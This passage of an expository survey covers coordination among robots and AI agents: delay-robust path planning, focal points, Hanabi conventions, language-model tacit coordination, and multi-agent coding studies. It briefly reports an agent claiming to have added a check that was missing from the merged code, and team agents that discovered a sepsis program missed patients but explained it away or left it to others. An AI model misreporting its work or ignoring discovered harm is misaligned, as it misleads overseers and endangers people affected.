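If robot 1 loses two steps at the start instead, robot 2 enters the alcove, comes out on schedule and parks in D while robot 1 is still behind it. Robot 1 then either hits robot 2 or, if it has a sensor that makes it stop, waits in C forever. Any robots following robot 1 get stuck too. Robots that plan independently could escape by replanning, but only if they can see each other.

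### Leaving slack

One remedy is to build spare time into the plan. Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, call a plan *k-robust* if the robots don't collide even when each is delayed by up to *k* steps. A plan has this property exactly when no two robots are due in the same cell within *k* steps of each other. Otherwise, a delay of at most *k* steps to the first robot would make them collide.

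The corridor plan is not 1-robust, because robot 1 is due in B one step after robot 2 is there. A 1-robust version has robot 1 start one step later and robot 2 spend two more steps in the alcove, so it takes six steps instead of four. The quickest *k*-robust plan for this corridor takes 2*k* + 4 steps, so a plan that tolerates five lost steps takes 14 steps even when no robot is late.

In return, as long as no robot loses more than *k* steps, each robot needs only a clock and its own position, and doesn't have to learn anything from the others while moving. The east robot at the narrow passage also allowed spare time by waiting a few extra steps, but here the planner adds it wherever paths cross.

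Slack adds few steps where robots have room to detour. On open 8-by-8 grids, Atzmon and colleagues found that ten robots needed 49 steps in total without slack, 51 with *k* = 1 and 53 with *k* = 2. On a video game map with over 43,000 cells, 30 robots needed about 3,818 steps in total without slack, and *k* = 2 added about 0.2 steps on average. But on the most cluttered small grids, *k* = 2 raised the total for six robots by 30 percent.

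Finding the plan becomes much harder as *k* grows. The table shows how many of 50 problems on a 16 by 16 grid the planner solved within five minutes:

| *k* | 5 robots | 10 robots | 15 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 35 |
| 4 | 47 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 | 41 | 15 | 1 |

The designer also has to choose *k* before the robots set off. Suppose each robot has a one in a thousand chance of losing more than *k* steps. In a fleet of 100, the chance that at least one robot will do so is about 10 percent. A larger *k* reduces this risk but slows all the robots down. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises robust planning for needing a lot of computation and being overly conservative.

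### Planning with delay probabilities

Spare time is most useful around the robots that are most likely to be late. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (Ma, Kumar and Koenig, 2016) gives each robot a probability *p* that a move fails and the robot stays put. A move then takes 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, so a robot whose moves fail half the time needs two.

The planner estimates when each robot will reach each cell on its path. It takes the time the robot reaches the previous cell or the time the robots it has to wait for are out of the way, whichever is later, and adds the average time for the move. It then searches for a plan in which the last robot arrives early. The estimates are somewhat too optimistic. For example, if two robots each need two steps on average for a move, the slower of the two needs 2.67 steps on average, but the planner would estimate 2.

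Knowing the probabilities does not by itself prevent collisions. In one test, 35 robots crossed a 30 by 30 grid, each with its own *p* between 0 and 1/2. Ma and colleagues ran the same plan a thousand times under each of three rules:

| Rule for carrying out the plan | Average steps until all arrive | Messages | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop for another robot | 67.82 | 0 | 16.68 |
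| Stay in lockstep with the whole fleet | 140.29 | 23,109 | 0 |
| Stop only where another robot has to pass first | 71.28 | 267 | 0 |

The first row shows what happens when robots follow this plan without sending messages. The comparison slightly understates how well such robots could do, because the planner assumed that they would use the third rule. A planner could instead add slack until the probability of a collision falls below a chosen limit. Atzmon and colleagues sketched such a method and called their first results promising, but some risk would remain.

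In lockstep, each robot tells all the others whenever it completes a step, and no robot starts the next step until all of them have caught up. Under the third rule, a robot sends a message only when another robot is waiting for it to clear a cell. This rule took about 1 percent as many messages as lockstep, and the robots finished only 5 percent later than if they had never stopped for each other. Tambe's helicopter pilots similarly sent fewer messages by communicating only when staying silent was likely to cause harm.

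This planner also solves fewer problems as the fleet grows. Within five minutes, it solved 94 percent of problems with 50 robots, 68 percent with 100, 10 percent with 150 and none with 200. It also requires the delay probabilities beforehand, a drawback that *BTPG-max* (2025) points out.

### Keeping the order and dropping the clock

The third rule builds on the idea in Hönig and colleagues' 2016 paper that a timed plan contains more than the robots need. To avoid collisions, it is enough to keep each robot's path and the order in which robots use each shared cell. In the corridor, the order is:

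- **Cell B:** robot 2, then robot 1.
- **Cell C:** robot 2, then robot 1, then robot 2 again.
- **Cell D:** robot 1, then robot 2.

A robot may enter a cell once the robot before it in that cell's order has left. If nobody is late, both robots finish in six steps, as with the 1-robust plan. If robot 2 loses ten steps at the start, robot 1 waits in A and both finish in 16 steps, whereas the 1-robust plan would have led to a collision.

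The 2016 method turns the order into a new timetable that allows for each robot's top speed, and the robots adjust their speeds to meet it. The 2018 method has no timetable. Each robot reports every completed action to a central monitor, which releases a robot's next action only when the actions it depends on are complete.

Without a timetable or a limit on delays, the robots need a message or a sighting at each crossing. Suppose robot 2 is in the alcove and gets neither. Its clock and memory are the same whether robot 1 has passed or has broken down in A, so it has to act the same way in both cases. If it comes out after some fixed time, it will block robot 1 whenever robot 1 is later than that. If it never comes out, it never reaches D. The robots need four such signals in the corridor, one each before robot 1 enters B and C, and one each before robot 2 enters C and D on the way back.

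A sighting can replace a message only if it shows who has passed. If robot 2 looks out of the alcove and sees that C is empty, it can't tell whether robot 1 has gone by or hasn't arrived yet, so it needs to have seen robot 1 pass.

The robots don't need common knowledge of the plan, however. In Ma and colleagues' version, a robot only has to know its own path, whom to notify, and how many messages it should have received from each of the others before its next move. If a message gets lost, the robot expecting it stops, and eventually so do any robots waiting for that robot. This can cause a deadlock but not a collision.

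Hönig and colleagues tested the 2018 method in a simulation of 50 warehouse robots carrying shelves to eight stations where people picked out items. The robots never collided, and over 500 seconds the stations were in use 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the robots moved in lockstep. A second test used six real robots and six simulated ones, and none collided even when the experimenters slowed one robot down and put a virtual obstacle in the way.

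Preserving the order is not the fastest way to deal with delays. Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, compared it with other responses for 20 robots on an 8 by 8 grid, where each move had a 10 percent chance of delay:

| Response to a delay | Total steps for all robots | Computing time during the run |
|---|---|---|
| All the robots that were on time wait | 521 | almost none |
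| Keep the order at each cell | 128 | almost none |
| Compute a new plan after every delay | 111 | 27 seconds |

New plans saved 13 percent of the steps, but the robots would have to wait for them or keep moving while the planner worked.

Slack and order also work well together. A robot can lose at most *T* steps in *T* steps, so if the plan is *T*-robust, the robots can go *T* steps without reporting and still not collide. At each report, they restore the slack by making some robots wait. With ten robots and the same chance of delay, Atzmon and colleagues measured how much this silence costs when the robots keep the planned order:

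| How often the robots report | Total steps for all robots |
|---|---|
| Every step | 48.7 |
| Every 2 steps | 52.3 |
| Every 4 steps | 58.7 |
| Every 6 steps | 65.8 |

Reporting only every six steps therefore made the journeys 35 percent longer. Reporting this rarely may still be worthwhile when the radio is slow or an enemy is listening, but a warehouse with reliable wireless has little reason to do it.

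### When the order itself is the problem

*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding Plan Execution* (2025) explains that a fixed order prevents collisions under any finite delay if the plan meets certain conditions. One condition is that the plan contains no rings of robots in which each moves into the cell the next is leaving. Four robots could circle a 2 by 2 square this way if they all moved at the same moment, but under the order-preserving rule each would wait for the next to move first, so none could start.

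Even without a ring, one slow robot can hold up many others. If it is first in the order at a busy junction, the rest have to wait for it even when they could safely go ahead, and they wait forever if it breaks down permanently.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the order in which robots go during the run. *BTPG-max* reviews several methods that let another robot go first when one is late, after checking that the new order contains no cycle, which would cause deadlock. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) keeps every path fixed and reverses groups of orderings, using a predictor of how well the robots will carry out each version. *Should I Replan?* (2026) addresses the harder choice of when to abandon the old plan, and describes a monitor that continually updates each action's expected finishing time.

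Finding the best repair can be hard even when the repair only makes robots wait. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) cites a proof that finding the fewest extra delays that make a disrupted plan safe is *APX-hard*. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most researchers doubt, no fast method can always get as close to the best answer as the designer wants.

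Changing the order also requires more communication than keeping it fixed. If robot 1 has received the new order for a junction and robot 2 still has the old one, both may try to go first. A central monitor can prevent this by making the change and releasing every move, but the robots then depend on their link to the monitor throughout the run.

### Avoiding collisions without a plan

Some robots have no shared plan and only react to what they see. In *reciprocal collision avoidance*, each robot watches its neighbours' positions and velocities and assumes that they will react as it does. If two robots are about to collide, each makes half of the correction. For example, if their centres must pass at least 0.5 metres apart but are on course to pass 0.1 metres apart, each robot moves over by 0.2 metres.

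Each robot has to make half the correction. If both made the full correction, they would pass 0.9 metres apart, and each might notice the excess and swing back onto a collision course. If only one robot followed the rule, they would come within 0.3 metres of each other and collide. The robots therefore rely on a convention about how to react, even though they have no plan for where to go. They exchange no messages, but they have to keep each other in sight.

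In a passage one robot wide, neither robot can move aside. If both slow down equally to avoid a collision, they stop facing each other. One has to reverse all the way out while the other keeps coming, which cannot happen if they share the correction equally. Nebel and colleagues say the approach fails in very narrow, complex environments, and that reactive methods like it cannot guarantee that every robot reaches its destination.

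### Learned policies

Robots can also learn from examples how to move. MAPF-GPT, a neural network from 2025, learned from about a billion observations, each paired with the action an expert planner chose. The planner saw the whole map, but each robot using the network sees only its surroundings and sends no messages. Vyaltsev and colleagues report that MAPF-GPT outperformed many other learned methods, but they call its lack of communication a major limitation.

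Their own network, LC-MAPF, lets robots within five cells of each other exchange four rounds of messages before each move. The network learns during training which messages help the receivers choose the expert's actions. With 3 million adjustable parameters, it outperformed an 85-million-parameter version of MAPF-GPT on a range of maps, including warehouse and city maps of a kind not included in its training data. The two networks also differ in design and training data, so messages may not account for the whole improvement.

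Robots that copy an expert perfectly can still clash at a narrow passage, because each picks its action at random, independently of the others. If the expert sends each of two robots first equally often, each imitator enters or waits with equal probability, whatever the other does. Always taking the more likely action is no better, because two robots with the same network and mirror-image views would both enter or both wait.

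*Decentralized Master-Mind* deals with this by having the robots negotiate before they move. Each robot starts with a randomly chosen intention, shares it with its neighbours, and revises it over several rounds. They commit to an action only after the last round, so their choices can depend on one another. This method generally led to more successes and shorter journeys than the other learned methods it was compared with.

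Local messages still can't help robots that are too far apart to exchange them. In tests of LC-MAPF, each robot saw five cells in every direction and received messages from the same distance. If two such robots enter a 12-cell passage from opposite ends at the same time, with no robot between them to relay messages, each is four cells inside when they first detect each other. One then has to back out, along with any robots that followed it in.

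## Do agents trained or prompted apart settle on the same plan?

Robots in a single warehouse usually get their priority rules from one designer. Agents from different developers may have no rule in common, so each must choose among equally good plans without knowing which one the others will choose. Their chances of choosing the same one depend on what else they share, such as a training method, training data or a sense of which option stands out.

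### Focal points

Schelling's couple in the department store look for an obvious meeting place. Such a place is a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. People can choose the same focal point without prior agreement if they notice the same feature and expect each other to act on it.

In 2010, Bardsley and colleagues tested this with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One Nottingham question had five options: win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, and win a trophy. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reuses the results and measures them by the *coordination index*, the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If *m* of *n* participants choose an option, that option contributes *m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1) to the index. For example, if eight of ten choose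 money and two choose chocolate, the index is (56 + 2)/90, or 0.64. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index, which is about 1 if people choose at random and, with five options, 5 if they all choose the same one.

| Instruction | Normalized index | Chance that two people match |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | 1.46 | 29% |
| Guess what another person picked | 3.58 | 72% |
| Choose the same option as a partner | 4.33 | 87% |

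When people simply picked, their tastes differed. When they had to match, most of them ignored their own tastes and chose money.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Focal points work because people share a language and a culture. An agent that learns a game from scratch has neither, and what seems obvious to it may be obvious only to its training partner. Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order. Players have a limited supply of hints, and each hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The game ends if the team misplays three cards.

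Most programs learn Hanabi by *self-play*, in which one program controls all the players and improves them together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents this way using SAD, a leading method at the time. The agents differed only in the design of their neural networks and the random numbers used in training. They averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with each other, which the paper calls *cross-play*.

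The agents had invented private conventions. In one pair, the first agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Neither reading is better, but a team has to settle on one. Agents that train together can do so over millions of games, as MACKRL's agents did with their joint policies, but agents meeting for the first time haven't had that chance.

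### Ruling out arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' remedy is a training method called *other-play*, which they explain with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Agents trained by self-play always settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so partners score 1 in training. But two agents trained separately will have settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average when paired. They would do much better by choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one an agent can single out without having trained with its partner.

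Other-play finds this lever by training each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. It uses only relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged, which are called *symmetries*. Let J be the average score, π₁ and π₂ the two players' policies, and φ a symmetry. The two methods then maximize different quantities:

self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

other-play: the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

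If the policy is to pull lever 3, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so the average score is 0.11. Relabelling doesn't affect a policy of pulling the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays 0.9. That policy averages 0.9, so other-play chooses it.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. One agent's blue may be its partner's red, so a convention that gives the fifth colour a special meaning no longer works in training. Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict whether each card is safe to play or discard:

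| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play hardly affected how well agents worked with familiar partners and greatly improved how well they worked with strangers. Card prediction alone helped even more with strangers, although its designers had not intended it for this purpose. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what the cards show, which makes them less likely to develop private codes.

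Other-play does not remove every private convention. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours doesn't change this convention, so other-play couldn't remove it. Such conventions were more common in larger networks.

The method also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so doing well with similar agents did not mean it could play well with people.

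Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, another can do no better than to use it too. This assumes that the agents have no shared labels for actions and states, such as a common language would provide. Two designers therefore don't have to agree on a plan, but they benefit from agreeing on how to choose one. Similarly, Nebel's robots had to reason at the same level before they could interpret each other's detours.

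Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be very hard to compute. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid needing this list by training a series of agents, each learning to play with the one before. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the agents in the series at the same time.

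*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, looking for any transformation of a policy that leaves its average score nearly unchanged, not just relabellings. When the researchers applied 11 learned transformations to Hanabi agents, the average score under other-play fell only from 23.59 to 23.34. Learned transformations could deal with private conventions that rearranging the colours misses. Hanabi remains the main test for such methods, so there is less evidence about tasks where nobody knows the rules exactly.

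### Focal points for language models

Language models differ from Hanabi agents because they have learned from human writing what "money" and "Saturday night" mean. Aharon and colleagues tested whether this gives them focal points. They put the 14 Amsterdam questions and 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. Their main analysis covers seven models from three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss. These are the normalized indices for people and for two of the families, averaged over the questions:

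| Questions | Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models did as well as people or better on most of these measures. This appears to be mainly because they tend to give the same answers whatever the instruction, while people changed their answers to suit the task. When people had to match a partner instead of just picking, their index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities.

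This tendency fails when the models don't habitually favour one option. On the question about prizes, the models most often chose chocolate, but their index when they had to match was 2.71, well below the human 4.33 and slightly below their own index when they just picked. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended towards 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, but the models nearly always chose whichever option came first.

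Taking the first option is a good convention only if both agents see the list in the same order. If three versions of a list each start with a different option, two agents that always take the first will match only a third of the time.

Raising GPT-oss's reasoning effort from low to medium or high did not help it coordinate and sometimes made its coordination worse. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote long arguments and then chose the first option anyway. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, a reason that few partners would think of.

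Simple changes to the prompt had larger effects. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Amsterdam or Nottingham raised Qwen's matching index from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions, and Llama's from 2.50 to 2.66 on the Nottingham ones. On a question about days and times, the same prompt led nearly all the models to choose Saturday night, as people do. Telling them to choose the option most different from the rest helped with the list of places, where almost all of them chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. But it lowered Qwen's average on the Nottingham questions from 2.14 to 1.69. Both prompts give the agents a rule for choosing, so some of the agreement comes from whoever wrote the prompt.

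### Coordination with something to lose

In the second game, the Bargaining Table, the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each have a square on a 9 by 9 board and separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With five disks there are 32 ways to agree completely, and a player who always claims everything will often be penalized.

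Aharon and colleagues paired language models with the recorded choices of 93 students. Two humans earned an average of 51.5 points between them. With a language model in one seat, the total was about 61. With a simple program that assigned every disk to the nearer player, the total was 66 when the program took one seat and 76 when it took the other. Two players who both claimed everything lost 41.6 points. The larger GPT-oss model did much better than the smaller one, but more reasoning again made no reliable difference.

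A third test asked models to predict where missing hikers would turn up, using maps of 65 real incidents. It measures whether a model recognises the places that attract people, though it is not a game between agents. Prompts about human movement and landmarks reduced the average error across all incidents by at most 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 classified the hiker's final location as near a salient feature, such as a trail junction or lake, the best prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified only 19 incidents this way, so the two leading models differed on which features are salient.

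### Copies, relatives and strangers

Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match more often than a mixed group does on both sets of questions, which they attribute to less varied answers. In Nottingham, people clearly did better than the three families pooled together, although the Llama models alone had a higher average index than people. Each family includes several versions of a model, so the same-family results are for related models, not exact copies.

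Answers matched less well when Aharon and colleagues drew them from both people and the larger GPT-oss model than when they drew them from people alone. The normalized matching index was 0.87 lower in Nottingham and 0.54 lower in Amsterdam. Telling the model about its partner's home city reduced these losses to 0.49 and 0.09.

Agents succeed on all of these questions by making the same choice. Most shared work is more like the narrow passage, where agents have to make different choices. Being alike doesn't help them do that unless they can tell which agent is which.

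### Two agents editing the same code

*CooperBench* tests shared work with 652 programming tasks. Each of two agents adds a feature to its own copy of the same program, and the features are compatible but usually affect the same code. Neither agent can see the other's assignment or edits. When both have finished, the researchers merge the two versions and run tests for both features. In the comparison condition, a single agent writes both features. The percentages below are calculated from the reported results:

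| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The success rates are out of date because all five models are from 2025, but comparing the columns is still useful. Pairs did worse than a single agent. Sending messages took up as much as a fifth of the pairs' steps but made no significant difference to their success.

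Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. When only versions that merged without repair are counted, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14 to 20 percent and Claude's from 12 to 17 percent. But an automatic repair step then recovered more of the work of pairs that worked without messages, and the advantage disappeared. A program can often fix overlapping edits afterwards, but incompatible designs are harder to repair. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed.

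Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent for other pairs, and the pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. These figures don't prove that an early plan prevents conflicts, because better organised pairs may plan early, give more specific details and also write better code. The experiment also didn't test silent agents that started with a shared plan, so it can't show how well such a plan would work by itself.

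The researchers read through 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong:

- **Expectation (42 percent):** one agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32 percent):** an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.
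- **Communication (26 percent):** the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

According to theories of joint intentions, telling a teammate something is a way to create mutual belief. The first of these failures shows that a teammate can receive a message without changing what it does.

On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Extra work alone doesn't seem to explain the fall. If each agent added another feature that had to work, and the features succeeded independently and as often as in the pairs, the rate would have fallen only to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 with four.

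### Builders disagree

Companies that build coding agents have reached different conclusions about such teams. In 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a conversation in which Yan compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, where information gets lost. Yan's example was a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, each must decide details that nobody specified, and the two parts may not fit together.

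According to *Cognition / Devin*, Yan proposes sharing the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. The simplest way to do this is to have a single agent do everything. This removes the coordination problem but loses the time saved by working in parallel.

How much a team loses to poor coordination depends on the task. Fortune (2025) describes a Google study of financial analysis in which a team with a central coordinator did 80 percent better than a single agent, and a team with narrow roles and no coordinator still did 57 percent better. Separate pieces of analysis can be useful even if the agents writing them never communicate, while two pieces of code may have to work together exactly.

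Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic showed that a team of coding agents can work with almost no communication. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents sent each other no messages and had no coordinator. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile the Linux operating system, and cost just under $20,000 to produce.

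The agents avoided duplicated work by claiming tasks in a shared folder:

1. An agent chooses a task and writes a small file there with the task's name. This file is a *lock*.
2. If two agents claim the same task, the version control system accepts one lock and forces the other agent to choose again.
3. The agent does the work, merges it with the others' changes, and removes the lock.

The folder is a visible plan that the agents write as they go. An agent can check it instead of predicting what its teammates will do or remembering what they said. Writing a lock is still communication during the work, even though it isn't addressed to anyone. If an agent stops working while it holds a lock, it can block a task until someone notices. The tokens that some robots pass around have the same weakness.

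Locks prevent two agents from claiming the same task, but they don't ensure that the tasks are separate. Carlini's agents usually took up the "next most obvious" problem. This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of unrelated tests. But compiling Linux was a single large task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The shared sense of what is obvious that helps people find each other in a department store had led every agent to the same bug.

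Carlini solved this by giving the agents different problems. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. Each agent then found different bugs in different files. Randomness works well here because the agents only need to work on different files, and it doesn't matter which agent gets which.

The agents also left notes for one another on progress and failed approaches, and Carlini gave some of them special roles, such as merging duplicated code. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes. The project is a single example without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of its success came from the locks, the tests or the model.

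The two sides have since moved closer. In an April 2026 post, which traeai reproduces, Cognition said that "the landscape is different" and that it now used several agents for certain jobs. ZenML describes some of these systems. In one, a separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per submission, 58 percent of them severe. Others manage week-long projects, although communication between agents remains difficult. Cognition advises letting only one agent write the code while others make suggestions, which keeps the code free of the conflicting decisions Yan warned about.

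### Problems that everyone leaves to someone else

A team's task list can leave out necessary work even when every task on it is assigned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such omitted work by giving the same assignment to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model, one of five versions of Anthropic's Claude.

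One assignment was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more.

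Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second assignment, to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

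Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. Those who did discover this were less likely to fix it, and sometimes explained it away or left it to a teammate. The lazy agents on Nebel's map got stuck in a similar way because each had a plan in which another agent acted.

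The researchers then tried several changes to the team. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable change combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

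To check the explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, and how much of the improvement remained after they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models:

| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement after adjustment |
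|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document's benefit barely changes, so it seems to have worked by making the programmers more cautious in their own parts. The improvement from group chat was not statistically significant.

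This analysis shows only an association, because the researchers didn't control which runs included testing or fixing. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour also knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Together, the lead and document still brought most teams close to the single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

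A third set of assignments, to write consulting proposals, gave similar results for Opus 4.1. Teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. Since every team consisted of copies of one Claude model, these failures did not come from differences in training. The copies shared a goal and any of them could have checked the finished work, but without a lead, nothing determined which one should.
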